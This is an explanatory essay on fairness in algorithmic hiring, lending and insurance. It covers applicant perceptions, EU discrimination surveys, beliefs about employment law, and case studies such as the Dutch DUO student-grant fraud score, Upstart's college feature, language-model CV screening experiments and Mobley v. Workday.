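The biographical inventory is the closest to a CV of the selection methods that psychologists have studied. This questionnaire about an applicant's past may cover schooling, earlier jobs and hobbies. *Selection Systems and Job Search Decisions* (1994) compared job seekers' reactions to five common methods. The job seekers considered interviews and cognitive ability tests more job-related than biographical inventories, personality tests or drug tests. They also thought that methods were less fair when they seemed less job-related.

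Applicants may prefer a method that predicts performance less well. Celani and colleagues describe a "justice dilemma", in which people react badly to highly valid selection procedures. Some research suggests that applicants prefer unstructured interviews to structured ones because they have more chance to make their case. An employer that switched from unstructured interviews to a fixed list of questions might therefore choose better staff but annoy candidates.

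The rule about proper questions also extends beyond protected attributes. In a 2006 experiment with hypothetical interviews, discriminatory questions made people think worse of the interviewer and feel less willing to accept a job offer or recommend the employer. Test-takers also object to questions they find invasive, at least when nobody explains why the employer needs the answer. For example, a question about how someone spends their weekends could seem invasive even though it isn't about sex, race or religion.

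Applied to a CV, the theory predicts different complaints about different features:

- **Employment gaps.** An applicant might accept that a long break can leave skills out of date. The stronger objection is probably that screening software never asks whether the gap was for illness, childcare or a failed business.
- **University.** An engineering degree is plainly relevant to an engineering job. The prestige of the university that awarded it is easier to dispute, especially for someone with ten years of experience.
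- **Postcode.** This says something about the length of the commute and nothing obvious about ability.
- **Hobbies.** Most have no visible connection to the job, and some people will consider them private.

These are only predictions, and ratings of whole tests can't confirm them, because someone who dislikes biographical inventories might object to every question or to just one. A direct study would show people otherwise identical CVs, tell them which feature had lowered the score, and ask whether that was fair. The complaint about gaps resembles what Kiviat's respondents said about borrowers with several recent addresses. A lender could not see why those borrowers had moved.

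### Reactions to software that makes the decision

Research on AI in hiring has mostly tested whether people prefer a human decision-maker. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Most were experiments in which people read about a decision, such as rejecting a job application, and learned that either a person or an algorithm had made it. People who were told that an algorithm had made the decision tended to consider it less fair and trust it less.

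The average correlation between algorithmic decisions and perceived fairness was −0.13, which is small. With groups of equal size, a correlation $r$ corresponds to a gap between the group averages of

$$d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

standard deviations, or about −0.26 here. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a human decision would give a higher fairness rating than one who read about an algorithm about 57% of the time. It would be 50% if the decision-maker made no difference.

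Results also varied a lot. Combining the meta-analysis's estimates of variation within and between studies gives a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the true correlation, larger than the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, people would rate the algorithm as fairer than a human in more than a quarter of comparisons.

Reactions differed most clearly between software that decides alone and software that advises a person. Across all the reactions that Moritz and colleagues examined, the average correlation was −0.16 for full automation and −0.04 for advice, and the second figure could easily be zero. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports a similar pattern. In its four studies, MTurk workers playing the part of applicants considered a purely algorithmic process less fair than one in which a human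 decided, with or without an algorithm's help. One likely reason, according to the paper, is that applicants doubt an algorithm can recognise what is unique about them.

Applicants reacted somewhat more negatively than human-resources professionals did (−0.14 against −0.07), but only nine samples covered professionals and the difference was not statistically significant. This is too little evidence to conclude that recruiters are happy with automated screening.

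None of these comparisons separates the algorithm from the information it uses. A participant who reads that "an algorithm" rejected an application may imagine it counting keywords, analysing a face on video or penalising a postcode. Some of the dislike of algorithms could therefore be dislike of the inputs people suspect they use. Researchers could test this by telling all participants exactly which features counted and varying only whether a person or an algorithm applied them.

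Choosing a fairness metric raises the separate question of who should get the jobs. Gilliland's model includes three principles for deciding this. Equity means rewarding people according to what they contribute, equality means giving everyone the same chance regardless of effort, and need means taking people's circumstances into account, for example through affirmative action. Truxillo and colleagues note that applicants may disagree about which principle applies.

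Among the group metrics, equal opportunity is closest to equity because it compares only people who merit the job. Demographic parity is a group version of equality. Both matches are loose because an applicant who believes in rewarding merit is thinking about individuals, and a system can satisfy either metric and still make a bad decision about a particular person. Celani and colleagues report that researchers have paid much less attention to equity and equality than to the ten procedural rules. Equal opportunity is harder to measure in hiring than in lending because hiring data often record only recruiters' choices.

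### What Europeans think puts a candidate at a disadvantage

Surveys of discrimination come closer to individual CV features. For Eurobarometer's *Discrimination in the EU* (2023), an official opinion survey covering all 27 member states, interviewers asked people in April and May 2023 to imagine a company choosing between two equally skilled and qualified candidates. They then asked which of 15 criteria "may, in your opinion, put one candidate at a disadvantage", and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

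| Criterion | EU average | Highest national figure |
|---|---|---|
| Age (too young or too old) | 52% | Sweden, 74% |
| Look (dress or presentation) | 50% | Netherlands, 75% |
| General physical appearance (size, weight, face) | 44% | Greece and Sweden, 59% |
| Disability | 43% | Sweden, 71% |
| Being Roma | 42% | Finland, 69% |
| Skin colour | 39% | Netherlands, 65% |
| Way of speaking or accent | 35% | Sweden, 72% |
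| Ethnic origin | 34% | Netherlands, 66% |
| Gender or sex | 31% | Netherlands, 50% |
| Gender identity | 29% | Netherlands, 50% |
| Sexual orientation | 24% | Greece, 47% |
| Name | 21% | Sweden, 59% |
| Sex characteristics (being intersex) | 20% | Netherlands, 33% |
| Religion or belief | 16% | Sweden, 44% |
| Address | 11% | Ireland, 29% |

The EU's employment directives do not mention look, physical appearance, accent, name or address. These are five of the fifteen criteria respondents could choose from, and their percentages add up to a third of all answers. Respondents therefore chose them about as often, on average, as the other ten.

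The question was about what happens, so the answers don't show that half of Europeans think it is unfair to judge candidates by their clothes. Someone can believe that a scruffy candidate will lose out and consider this reasonable, whereas few people would say the same about skin colour. Stipulating that both candidates are equally qualified makes the disadvantage sound unfair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because "skills and qualifications" might not include dressing well for an interview.

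The answers show which features people connect with ethnic discrimination. Among respondents who regarded themselves as a minority because of their skin colour, 42% chose the candidate's name and 25% chose the address, compared with 19% and 11% of people who did not belong to any minority. The two groups chose the candidate's look at almost the same rate (49% and 50%). The most natural explanation is that respondents with dark skin see names and addresses as signals of ethnic origin, and dress as a separate issue that affects everybody. Kiviat's respondents and the credit auditors seldom made proxy arguments of this kind.

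National differences suggest that the percentages don't measure rates of discrimination. Swedes were almost five times as likely as Croatians to choose accent (72% and 15%), but accents probably don't matter five times as much to Swedish employers. Respondents who stayed in education until at least age 20 also chose each criterion more often than those who left by 15. For example, 27% of the first group chose name, compared with 11% of the second. Public debate and education probably make people more aware of these forms of discrimination, or at least more willing to mention them to an interviewer. People with the least schooling might be the most exposed to some of them.

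Elsewhere in the survey, interviewers defined discrimination for respondents as being "treated unfavourably compared with others based on arbitrary criteria". This is much broader than the legal definition because it has no list of grounds. In 2023 Eurobarometer asked for the first time about discrimination based on socio-economic situation, and 49% of respondents said it was widespread in their country. The same share said this about discrimination based on disability, which EU law has prohibited at work for over two decades.

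### Reasons people give for their own bad treatment

People also mention unprotected grounds when they describe their own experiences. About one in five respondents (21%) said they had experienced discrimination or harassment in the previous 12 months, according to a summary of the same survey, *Discrimination in the European Union* (2023). The grounds they mentioned most included age and gender, but also political opinions, socio-economic situation and general physical appearance. Public places and work were the most common settings.

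US researchers often use the Everyday Discrimination Scale, first published in 1997. Respondents say how often they experience slights such as poorer service in shops or being treated as if they were not clever. Those who report such treatment then answer the question "What do you think is the main reason for these experiences?" The standard answers include race, gender and age, as well as height, weight, other aspects of appearance, and education or income level. In a national survey called Midlife in the United States, the share of adults who reported discrimination because of weight or height rose from 7% in 1995–96 to 12% in 2004–06. These figures cover shops, clinics and schools as well as work. Only a few places, such as Michigan and New York City, ban employers from discriminating on the basis of weight or height.

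These answers are good evidence of how people interpret their own experience, but weak evidence of why an employer turned someone down. A rejected applicant rarely sees the other CVs or the reasons for the decision. An overweight woman of 58 who hears nothing after an interview may suspect her age, her weight or her sex, and the "main reason" question makes her pick one, though she could be wrong about all three. When software screens CVs, applicants are at least as likely to miss unfair treatment as to suspect it wrongly, because someone whose CV lost points for a gap will usually get the same email as everyone else and may never suspect anything.

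Survey design also affects the totals. In *The extent and nature of discrimination*, the OECD compares self-reported rates from Eurobarometer and other surveys, including one by the insurer AXA. To make the comparison fairer, it recalculates the rates for people aged 18 to 64 in the same six countries, but this cannot remove differences in wording. Respondents are more likely to mention "education or income level" if they can choose it from a card than if they have to think of it themselves.

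### What workers think the law forbids

Many of these respondents may assume that the treatment they describe is illegal. Pauline Kim, a US law professor, tested a similar assumption about dismissal. Under employment at will, the rule in almost every US state, a private employer can dismiss staff for any reason or none unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. Before her study, hardly anyone had tested the claim by the rule's defenders that workers understood it and accepted it in return for other benefits.

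Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, surveyed people waiting to claim unemployment benefits at six offices in and around St Louis, Missouri, in late 1996. She approached 398 people, and 337 took part. They were quite unlike the young graduates who audited the credit model. Only about 13% had a four-year degree, and nearly half had earned less than $15,000 a year in their last job. Kim described eight dismissals and asked whether each was lawful. She told respondents to assume that the employee had no contract covering job security and that the employer was not discriminating by race, sex, national origin, religion, age or disability.

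| Reason for dismissal | Respondents who called it unlawful | Missouri law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The employer dislikes the employee | 89% | Lawful |
| The employer wrongly believes the employee stole money | 87% | Lawful |
| Someone else will do the job for less | 82% | Lawful |
| The employee reported a colleague's theft to a supervisor | 79% | Lawful |
| The employee reported fire-safety violations to a government agency | 89% | Unlawful |
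| The employee refused to take part in illegal billing | 87% | Unlawful |
| There is not enough work | 19% | Lawful |
| The employee's work is unsatisfactory | 8% | Lawful |

Respondents were as sure that dismissal for personal dislike was illegal as they were about dismissal for reporting fire hazards, though the law prohibited only the second. Their answers make sense if they thought an employer needed a good reason to dismiss someone. Kim had excluded the main protected grounds in her instructions, so respondents can't have been relying on those.

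A clear written warning made little difference. Kim asked again about the employee dismissed for a cheaper replacement, this time adding that the company's personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Of the respondents who had called the dismissal unlawful the first time, 74% still did.

Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, found much the same in California and New York. Estlund (2002) reports in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* that 88% of the Californians and 91% of the New Yorkers thought it was unlawful to fire someone out of personal dislike. She also cites a national survey by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers in which 83% said the law forbade firing someone for no reason.

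Kim argues that many people wrongly assume the law requires employers to give reasons for dismissal because they confuse a widely shared norm of fairness with an enforceable right. Employers usually do give reasons, and most workers think they should. In her data, this norm influenced people's answers more than most facts about their background or experience did. Estlund calls the assumption a "fairness heuristic" and suggests that employers reinforce it by holding hearings and justifying dismissals, which they do partly because they overestimate the risk of being sued. Most employers agree with their staff that dismissal without cause is wrong, but they know that it is generally legal.

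Kim reports an earlier suggestion from other critics of the rule that laws against dismissing people for their race or sex may have led workers to expect protection from arbitrary dismissal in general. On this view, people understand the examples in discrimination law but don't realize that it covers only a list of attributes. Estlund argues that workers may ignore the manual's whole warning as bluster, because they know that an employer can't dismiss someone for being Black and therefore that "for any reason" is false.

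If people think the same way about hiring, an applicant who loses points for a postcode or a hobby will assume the law already forbids it. Kim worried mainly that workers who believe they have job security have no reason to bargain for it. Similarly, people who believe the law bans arbitrary screening have little reason to demand an audit that checks for it.

But Kim asked only about dismissal. People may expect a good reason more strongly when someone loses a job than when someone fails to get one, because an employee has usually done the work for some time and made plans around the income. Kim's respondents would also have been closer to the truth in Britain, where employers generally need a fair reason to dismiss established staff. British employers can still reject job applicants for an arbitrary reason, as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully or break another specific rule.

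## Deployed systems in which an unprotected feature caused the dispute

Unprotected features have caused serious harm in at least one well-documented case. The Dutch government apologised to students and announced €61 million in compensation after using a fraud score based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. People have also objected to lenders using the college a borrower attended, insurers using a driver's job, and hiring software whose results depend on a CV's layout.

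| System | Features in dispute | Main complaint | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, student grants | Type of education, distance from parents, age | Stood in for migration background | Government has apologised and announced compensation |
| Upstart, personal loans | College attended | Stood in for race | Talks ended without full agreement in 2024 |
| US car insurance | Occupation, education | Raises prices for people in low-paid jobs | Legal in most states |
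| Language models that rate CVs | Layout, wording, writing software | Irrelevant to the job | Evidence from experiments only |
| Workday, hiring software | College attended, medical leave | Stood in for race or disability | Court has not decided |

The complaints are that a feature stands in for a protected attribute, burdens a disadvantaged group that the law does not list, or has nothing to do with the decision. Some cases involve more than one of these complaints.

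These cases are not a random sample, because somebody had to notice each problem and a journalist, campaigner or lawyer then had to think it worth pursuing. US lawyers have more reason to take a case if they can link the feature to race, sex or age, so features that are merely irrelevant seldom reach court. Systems that use odd features harmlessly don't make the news. The cases can therefore show how the harm happens, but not how common it is. None concerns a telephone or the purpose of a loan, two of the features that lay auditors of the German credit model often picked.

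### Where Dutch students lived

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* puts the difference at about €2,000 a year. Some students registered at another address but still lived at home, which a junior minister estimated in 2011 cost tens of millions of euros a year. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a simple formula to help choose whose address to check.

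The formula gave each student a score from 0 to 180, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Vocational students got more points than university students, younger students more than older ones, and students living near their parents more than those living farther away. DUO classed a score of 60 or more as high risk. Staff then decided whom to investigate, and investigators looked at students' social media and at who else lived at the address. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), living with a brother or an aunt counted as a sign of possible fraud, although the law entitled those students to the larger grant.

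DUO had no proper evidence for the distance rule, though the rule is plausible because it is easier to pretend to live around the corner than at the other end of the country. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the criteria were based on "experience and common sense", with no objective justification. DUO also never evaluated how well the formula worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Holstege and colleagues studied 298,882 student records from 2014 and 2019, but only 3,179 of those students had been through a manual review that could show whether they were entitled to the grant.

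DUO scored more than 350,000 students and accused almost 10,000 people of fraud. The formula was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high risk as students of Dutch descent, according to Ad Valvas, a news site covering VU Amsterdam. Holstege and colleagues used clustering to sort the students from 2014 into groups. In the group with the most vocational students and the shortest distances from home, half were high risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In a group of university students who mostly lived far from their parents, the figures were 3% and 10%.

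Age, the only protected attribute in the formula, probably reduced the disparity. Students aged 23 or over were more likely to have a non-European background, so giving extra points to younger students would on its own have favoured students with that background. Type of education and distance therefore probably account for most of the disparity.

The formula explains only part of what happened to these students. *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (Erasmus Magazine, 2023) reports a survey of 70 lawyers about court cases over the grant. The 32 who shared information had handled 376 cases, and said that 367 of them (98%) involved a student with a migrant background. Holstege and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the students scored in 2014 had a non-European background. If the formula flagged them at twice the rate of everyone else, they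 would make up only about a third of those flagged. The gap between a third and 98% could come from the investigators' choices, which students hired these lawyers, or a broader definition of "migrant background". Removing the two features might therefore have left much of the unequal treatment in place.

DUO initially said nobody had warned it about discrimination, but Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* then reported at least three warnings, from two lawyers and a student. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the algorithm and apologised in 2024 for "indirect discrimination", as Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* reports. When Statistics Netherlands supplied better data that May, he told parliament in a letter that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", as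 quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). A former student told researchers for Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) that things seemed to be improving in schools but going badly at a large organisation like DUO.

DUO had not used data on migration background, and needed Statistics Netherlands to measure the disparity. But it already knew each student's type of education and distance from home. In 2012, someone who thought it unfair to suspect vocational students more than university students could have asked DUO for its evidence without knowing anything about the students' ethnicity.

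### The college a borrower attended

Upstart, a US company, runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will repay. When it launched the platform in 2014, it said it wanted to approve more people with short credit histories. Lenders can learn little from a conventional credit score about a 23-year-old who has never had a loan, so Upstart added information about education and employment.

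One of these inputs was based on the applicant's college. Upstart grouped colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. A review by Senator Warren's office lists eight groups, with 999 colleges in the lowest and seven in the highest. An applicant with excellent scores who had attended a college in the lowest group was therefore grouped with weaker students. The office criticised judging individuals by other people's characteristics in this way. Kiviat's survey respondents made much the same complaint about judging borrowers by their number of recent addresses.

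In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more for loans through Upstart if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. After talks with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, the company agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its lending model as an independent monitor.

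Upstart changed the college feature before any testing began. It dropped admission scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of the adjusted colleges earn $40,000 on average, and graduates of other colleges $50,000. An adjusted college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment removes the average gap between the two groups of colleges, but the model still assesses applicants by what other graduates earn.

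The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. A close proxy is a feature that helps the model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. The monitor's method could not detect proxies that the model created by combining inputs. The report also found that Black applicants had a substantially lower approval rate than non-Hispanic white applicants. An earlier Relman Colfax report explains that this comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness and did not by itself prove a violation.

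These findings don't settle the original argument about colleges. The monitor tested the revised feature, took no position on the centre's study, and measured the approval gap for the whole model without saying how much of it came from education. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap was an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores.

Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about how to fix it. The monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the approval gap with only a small loss of accuracy. For example, if the existing model scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, with a plausible range of 78 to 82, the monitor would accept an alternative that scored 79 because it falls within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. If the alternative consistently scored about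 one point lower on the same borrowers, Upstart could reject it.

Upstart's comparison is better at detecting a small loss of accuracy, but it can't show whether the loss matters. The monitor found the two models almost indistinguishable at predicting default alone. Upstart replied that its business depended on investors who also cared about early repayment and were very sensitive to accuracy. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart now faces less legal pressure to give way, because the 2026 version of Regulation B no longer recognises the effects test.

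There is also evidence that Upstart's approach helped people with thin credit files. Its 2017 agreement with the CFPB called for regular reports on lending and compliance (CFPB, 2020). In August 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved.

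These figures came from the company and compare two whole models, so they don't isolate the benefit of education data. Still, they are a reason not to assume that removing an unpopular feature will help the people it seems to insult. A young graduate of an unfashionable college might prefer a lender that considers her college to one that rejects her for having no credit history.

### A driver's job and education

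The main complaint in car insurance does not depend on a link with a protected attribute. The Consumer Federation of America obtained documents showing that GEICO, then the fourth-largest US car insurer, used education and occupation to set premiums and decide whom to insure. The company did this in 44 states, according to the federation's *GEICO Ties Insurance Rates to Education, Occupation* (2006).

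Campaigners later tested the ten largest car insurers by requesting online quotes for an invented driver, changing only the driver's education and occupation (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). Five of the companies asked for this information. The method is a flip test, carried out from outside the company and on a price instead of a yes-or-no decision.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, found that seven of the ten largest insurers in California charged drivers without degrees or well-paid professions 3.5% to 14.7% more. In a separate test in Los Angeles, GEICO's quote for a driver with a perfect record rose by about 20%, or $276 a year, if the driver was a firefighter or vocational nurse, according to InsuranceNewsNet.

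The testers changed nothing else, so these results are strong evidence that the price depended directly on job or education. They are weaker evidence of the total burden on low-paid workers, because the testers chose the profiles and had an interest in finding large differences, and because a few quotes cannot show how many real customers paid the higher price.

Insurers have a business reason to care about income even if poorer people drive just as safely. InsuranceNewsNet's *Car insurance premiums based on job, education can ding low-wage workers* reports that wealthy customers often pay for minor damage themselves to keep their premiums from rising. A cashier and a lawyer could therefore have equally good driving records and cost the insurer different amounts. The article also quotes someone saying that avoiding the lowest-earning tenth of people would remove "a lot of the volatility and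 unpredictability of our business".

That explanation would satisfy an actuary but probably not many drivers. *According to National Survey, Consumers Disapprove of Factors that Auto Insurers Use* (Consumer Federation of America, 2012) reports that respondents did not think it fair to set prices by education or occupation. A cashier who pays more because other cashiers make small claims could reasonably say that her job has nothing to do with her driving.

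The dispute is also about race. Consumer Watchdog's *Race and income shouldn't be part of auto insurance rates* cites research by the Consumer Federation of America and Florida's insurance regulator that found discrimination by race and income. But white cashiers also pay the higher price, and would still pay it if insurers eliminated the racial difference.

Consumer Watchdog lists California, Georgia, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New York as states that ban insurers from using education and occupation to set premiums, although New York's ban is conditional. Despite California's ban, insurers there gave discounts to members of favoured professions, which campaigners regarded as a surcharge on everyone else. In *Reaction To New CA Insurance Department Rules To Limit Education & Occupation*, Consumer Watchdog argued that insurers were breaking the law because the state had never approved either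 factor. The state's insurance department proposed rules to limit the discounts.

### Inputs that change a CV's score

Outsiders can rarely test the screening software that employers use, so most of the evidence on hiring comes from experiments in which researchers give CVs to language models. The results for race have changed quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models with pairs of CVs that differed in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. Every model released since 2024 either treated the two applicants alike or favoured the Black applicant by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. An employer that tested only for bias against Black applicants could therefore conclude that its model was unbiased.

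A candidate's college can affect how a language model rates their CV. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) paired real CVs with job adverts from 40 occupational groups and replaced the candidates' names and colleges. The colleges included Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known institutions. Twelve models rated each match from 1 to 10. College affected the ratings in more occupations than gender or race did. For Llama 3.1, it made a detectable difference in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the previous version.

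The effects were often tiny, though. For Llama 3.1, attending a women's college or a historically Black college instead of an Ivy League one changed the average rating by no more than about 0.03 points. GPT-4o's ratings showed almost no difference. A gap that small would matter only when an employer was choosing between candidates with nearly identical scores.

A model that responds to the layout of a CV is harder to defend than one that responds to a college. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five ways. One version used bullet points, and the others used paragraphs, extra wording, AI-polished prose or the kind of jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. The facts stayed the same. Each model scored the CVs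 one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{M}\sum \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{sign}(s_i'-s_j')\neq\operatorname{sign}(s_i-s_j)\}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are two candidates' scores with the original CVs, $s_i'$ and $s_j'$ are their scores after both CVs change in the same way, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The flip rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6% across models. The model that most often ranked the stronger candidate higher did so 78.1% of the time, but its flip rate was still 29.6%.

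These numbers make the models look slightly worse than they are. A change from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a flip, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so those pairs had no right order. Both CVs in a pair also changed format together, so the experiment measured instability and did not show that any format gives an applicant an advantage. The models were also small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

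*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that most of the language models tested preferred their own versions of CVs to the human-written ones, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The study used 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became common, and had several models produce new versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The difference was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

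An applicant usually can't know which model an employer uses, and the choice of writing software is irrelevant to most jobs. No discrimination law lists people who write their own CVs as a protected group. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing by 17% to 63%.

A model can also respond too little to information that should matter. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit, asked models for both scores and yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, and found that the yes-or-no decisions were not sensitive enough to reflect relevant changes in qualifications. Such a model could score well on a flip test of irrelevant features because its answers hardly change whatever the CV contains.

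Evidence on employment gaps is thinner. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with gaps perform as well as those without, and all ten tended to agree that they do. That is what the models say when asked directly, but they might still mark down a CV with a gap. *BiasLab* could find no published study that had established whether candidates with gaps do perform as well. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, about half of the companies surveyed said they filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months. The companies had chosen this rule themselves, so a fairer language model would not remove it.

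Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Since racial gaps changed so much between model generations, the effects of layout and college may have changed too. Employers may also use different models from the ones researchers tested.

### Mobley v. Workday and other lawsuits

The best-known hiring lawsuit may eventually provide evidence from software that employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and received only rejections, some within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age and disability.

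Unprotected features matter in the case as possible proxies for protected ones. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Another plaintiff alleges that hiring software can use signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) lists gaps in employment history among these signs.

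In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim about medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she decided only that an earlier order had allowed the plaintiff to add these allegations, not that Workday's software penalises medical leave.

Workday denies wrongdoing, saying its technology considers only job qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs can't check this against the company's own bias tests, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

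The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. The court gave preliminary approval to a collective age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 the judge refused to allow Workday an early appeal of a ruling on the age claims. In September the plaintiffs asked for approval of wider class claims. In November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

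Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison gives Workday limited support because rejection and silence are common with or without the software. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. A modest effect could therefore easily go unnoticed in the plaintiffs' own accounts. Workday's stronger point is that most people in the age group have not shown that the tools scored them at all.

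In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black job applicant, sued the US broadcaster Sirius XM. He alleges that the company's screening software used colleges, work histories and postcodes in ways that disadvantaged Black applicants. Like Mobley, Harper has to show a link between these features and race.

Applicants who sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in January 2026 argue that its candidate scores are a kind of consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a court agrees, people would have the right to see the information behind a score and correct mistakes. The applicants don't have to show that any feature harmed a protected group. But the Act mainly deals with accuracy, so an employer could probably still reject someone for an employment gap or a postcode that the report had recorded correctly.

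## Arguments over which features can make a decision discriminatory

Mobley and Harper must connect a college or a postcode to race before a US court will take their complaints seriously. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this requirement is morally justified. Two cases based on the German credit data help to compare their positions.

A cleaner applies for a loan, and the model takes points off because her job is unskilled. Another applicant wants to borrow €5,000, and the model takes points off because he asks for 48 months to repay it instead of 12. Assume that both features really do predict default. Loan duration does so partly by arithmetic, because a longer loan leaves more time for something to go wrong. If a borrower has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in any month, the chance of default over $n$ months is

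$$1-0.995^{\,n},$$

which is about 6% for 12 months and 21% for 48. The borrower is equally reliable in both cases. An unskilled job is different, because it probably predicts default through low pay and insecure work.

Some of the disagreement is about what "discrimination" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a minimal definition: an act is discriminatory if it disadvantages someone because of a trait. That covers the cleaner, and arguably the man with the long loan, but it doesn't imply that the lender did anything wrong. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) treats unfairness as broader than discrimination. So someone can deny that the lender discriminates against the cleaner and still think it treats her unfairly.

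### The case for a short list

Every prediction about people sorts them by some feature, and few people object when a lender uses missed payments. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) writes that differentiating between people is not wrong in itself, but often is wrong when it depends on their membership of different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how other people treat you in many areas of life. Groups defined by race or sex clearly qualify. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives toenail length as an example of a trait that typically wouldn't define such a group.

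One reason to care about salience is that harm accumulates. If an eccentric employer rejects everyone with blue eyes, those people can apply elsewhere, but someone rejected for their skin colour may meet the same prejudice from the next employer, a landlord and the police. Each incident adds a little to the disadvantage of a group that is already badly off.

The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan reaches a fairly short list of protected features by different reasoning. He thinks discrimination law exists to reduce large and lasting disadvantages between groups, as Wachter (2022) explains in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*. The characteristic that defines a protected group must be either morally irrelevant, like ethnicity, or a valuable choice, like religion. The group's disadvantage must be more than a minor inconvenience and will usually affect several areas of life. On this view, the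 law could protect unattractive people, who face lasting disadvantage, but not people with a particular eye colour. A group doesn't need a long history of oppression to qualify, although one makes future disadvantage more likely.

A short list, such as the nine characteristics in the UK's Equality Act, also lets lenders know which comparisons could lead to a discrimination claim. If any trait could support a claim, a lender would have to be ready to defend every input, and a machine-learning model may have hundreds. In a related argument, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) opposes new fairness rules for algorithms on the ground that current discrimination law already does most of what is needed.

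Defenders of a short list can easily justify leaving out loan duration, because nobody gets worse treatment from a doctor or a landlord for having a four-year loan. An unskilled job is harder to leave out, because people treat cleaners and surgeons differently in many settings. If salience is the test, social class probably passes it, and a person's job is one of the main signs of class.

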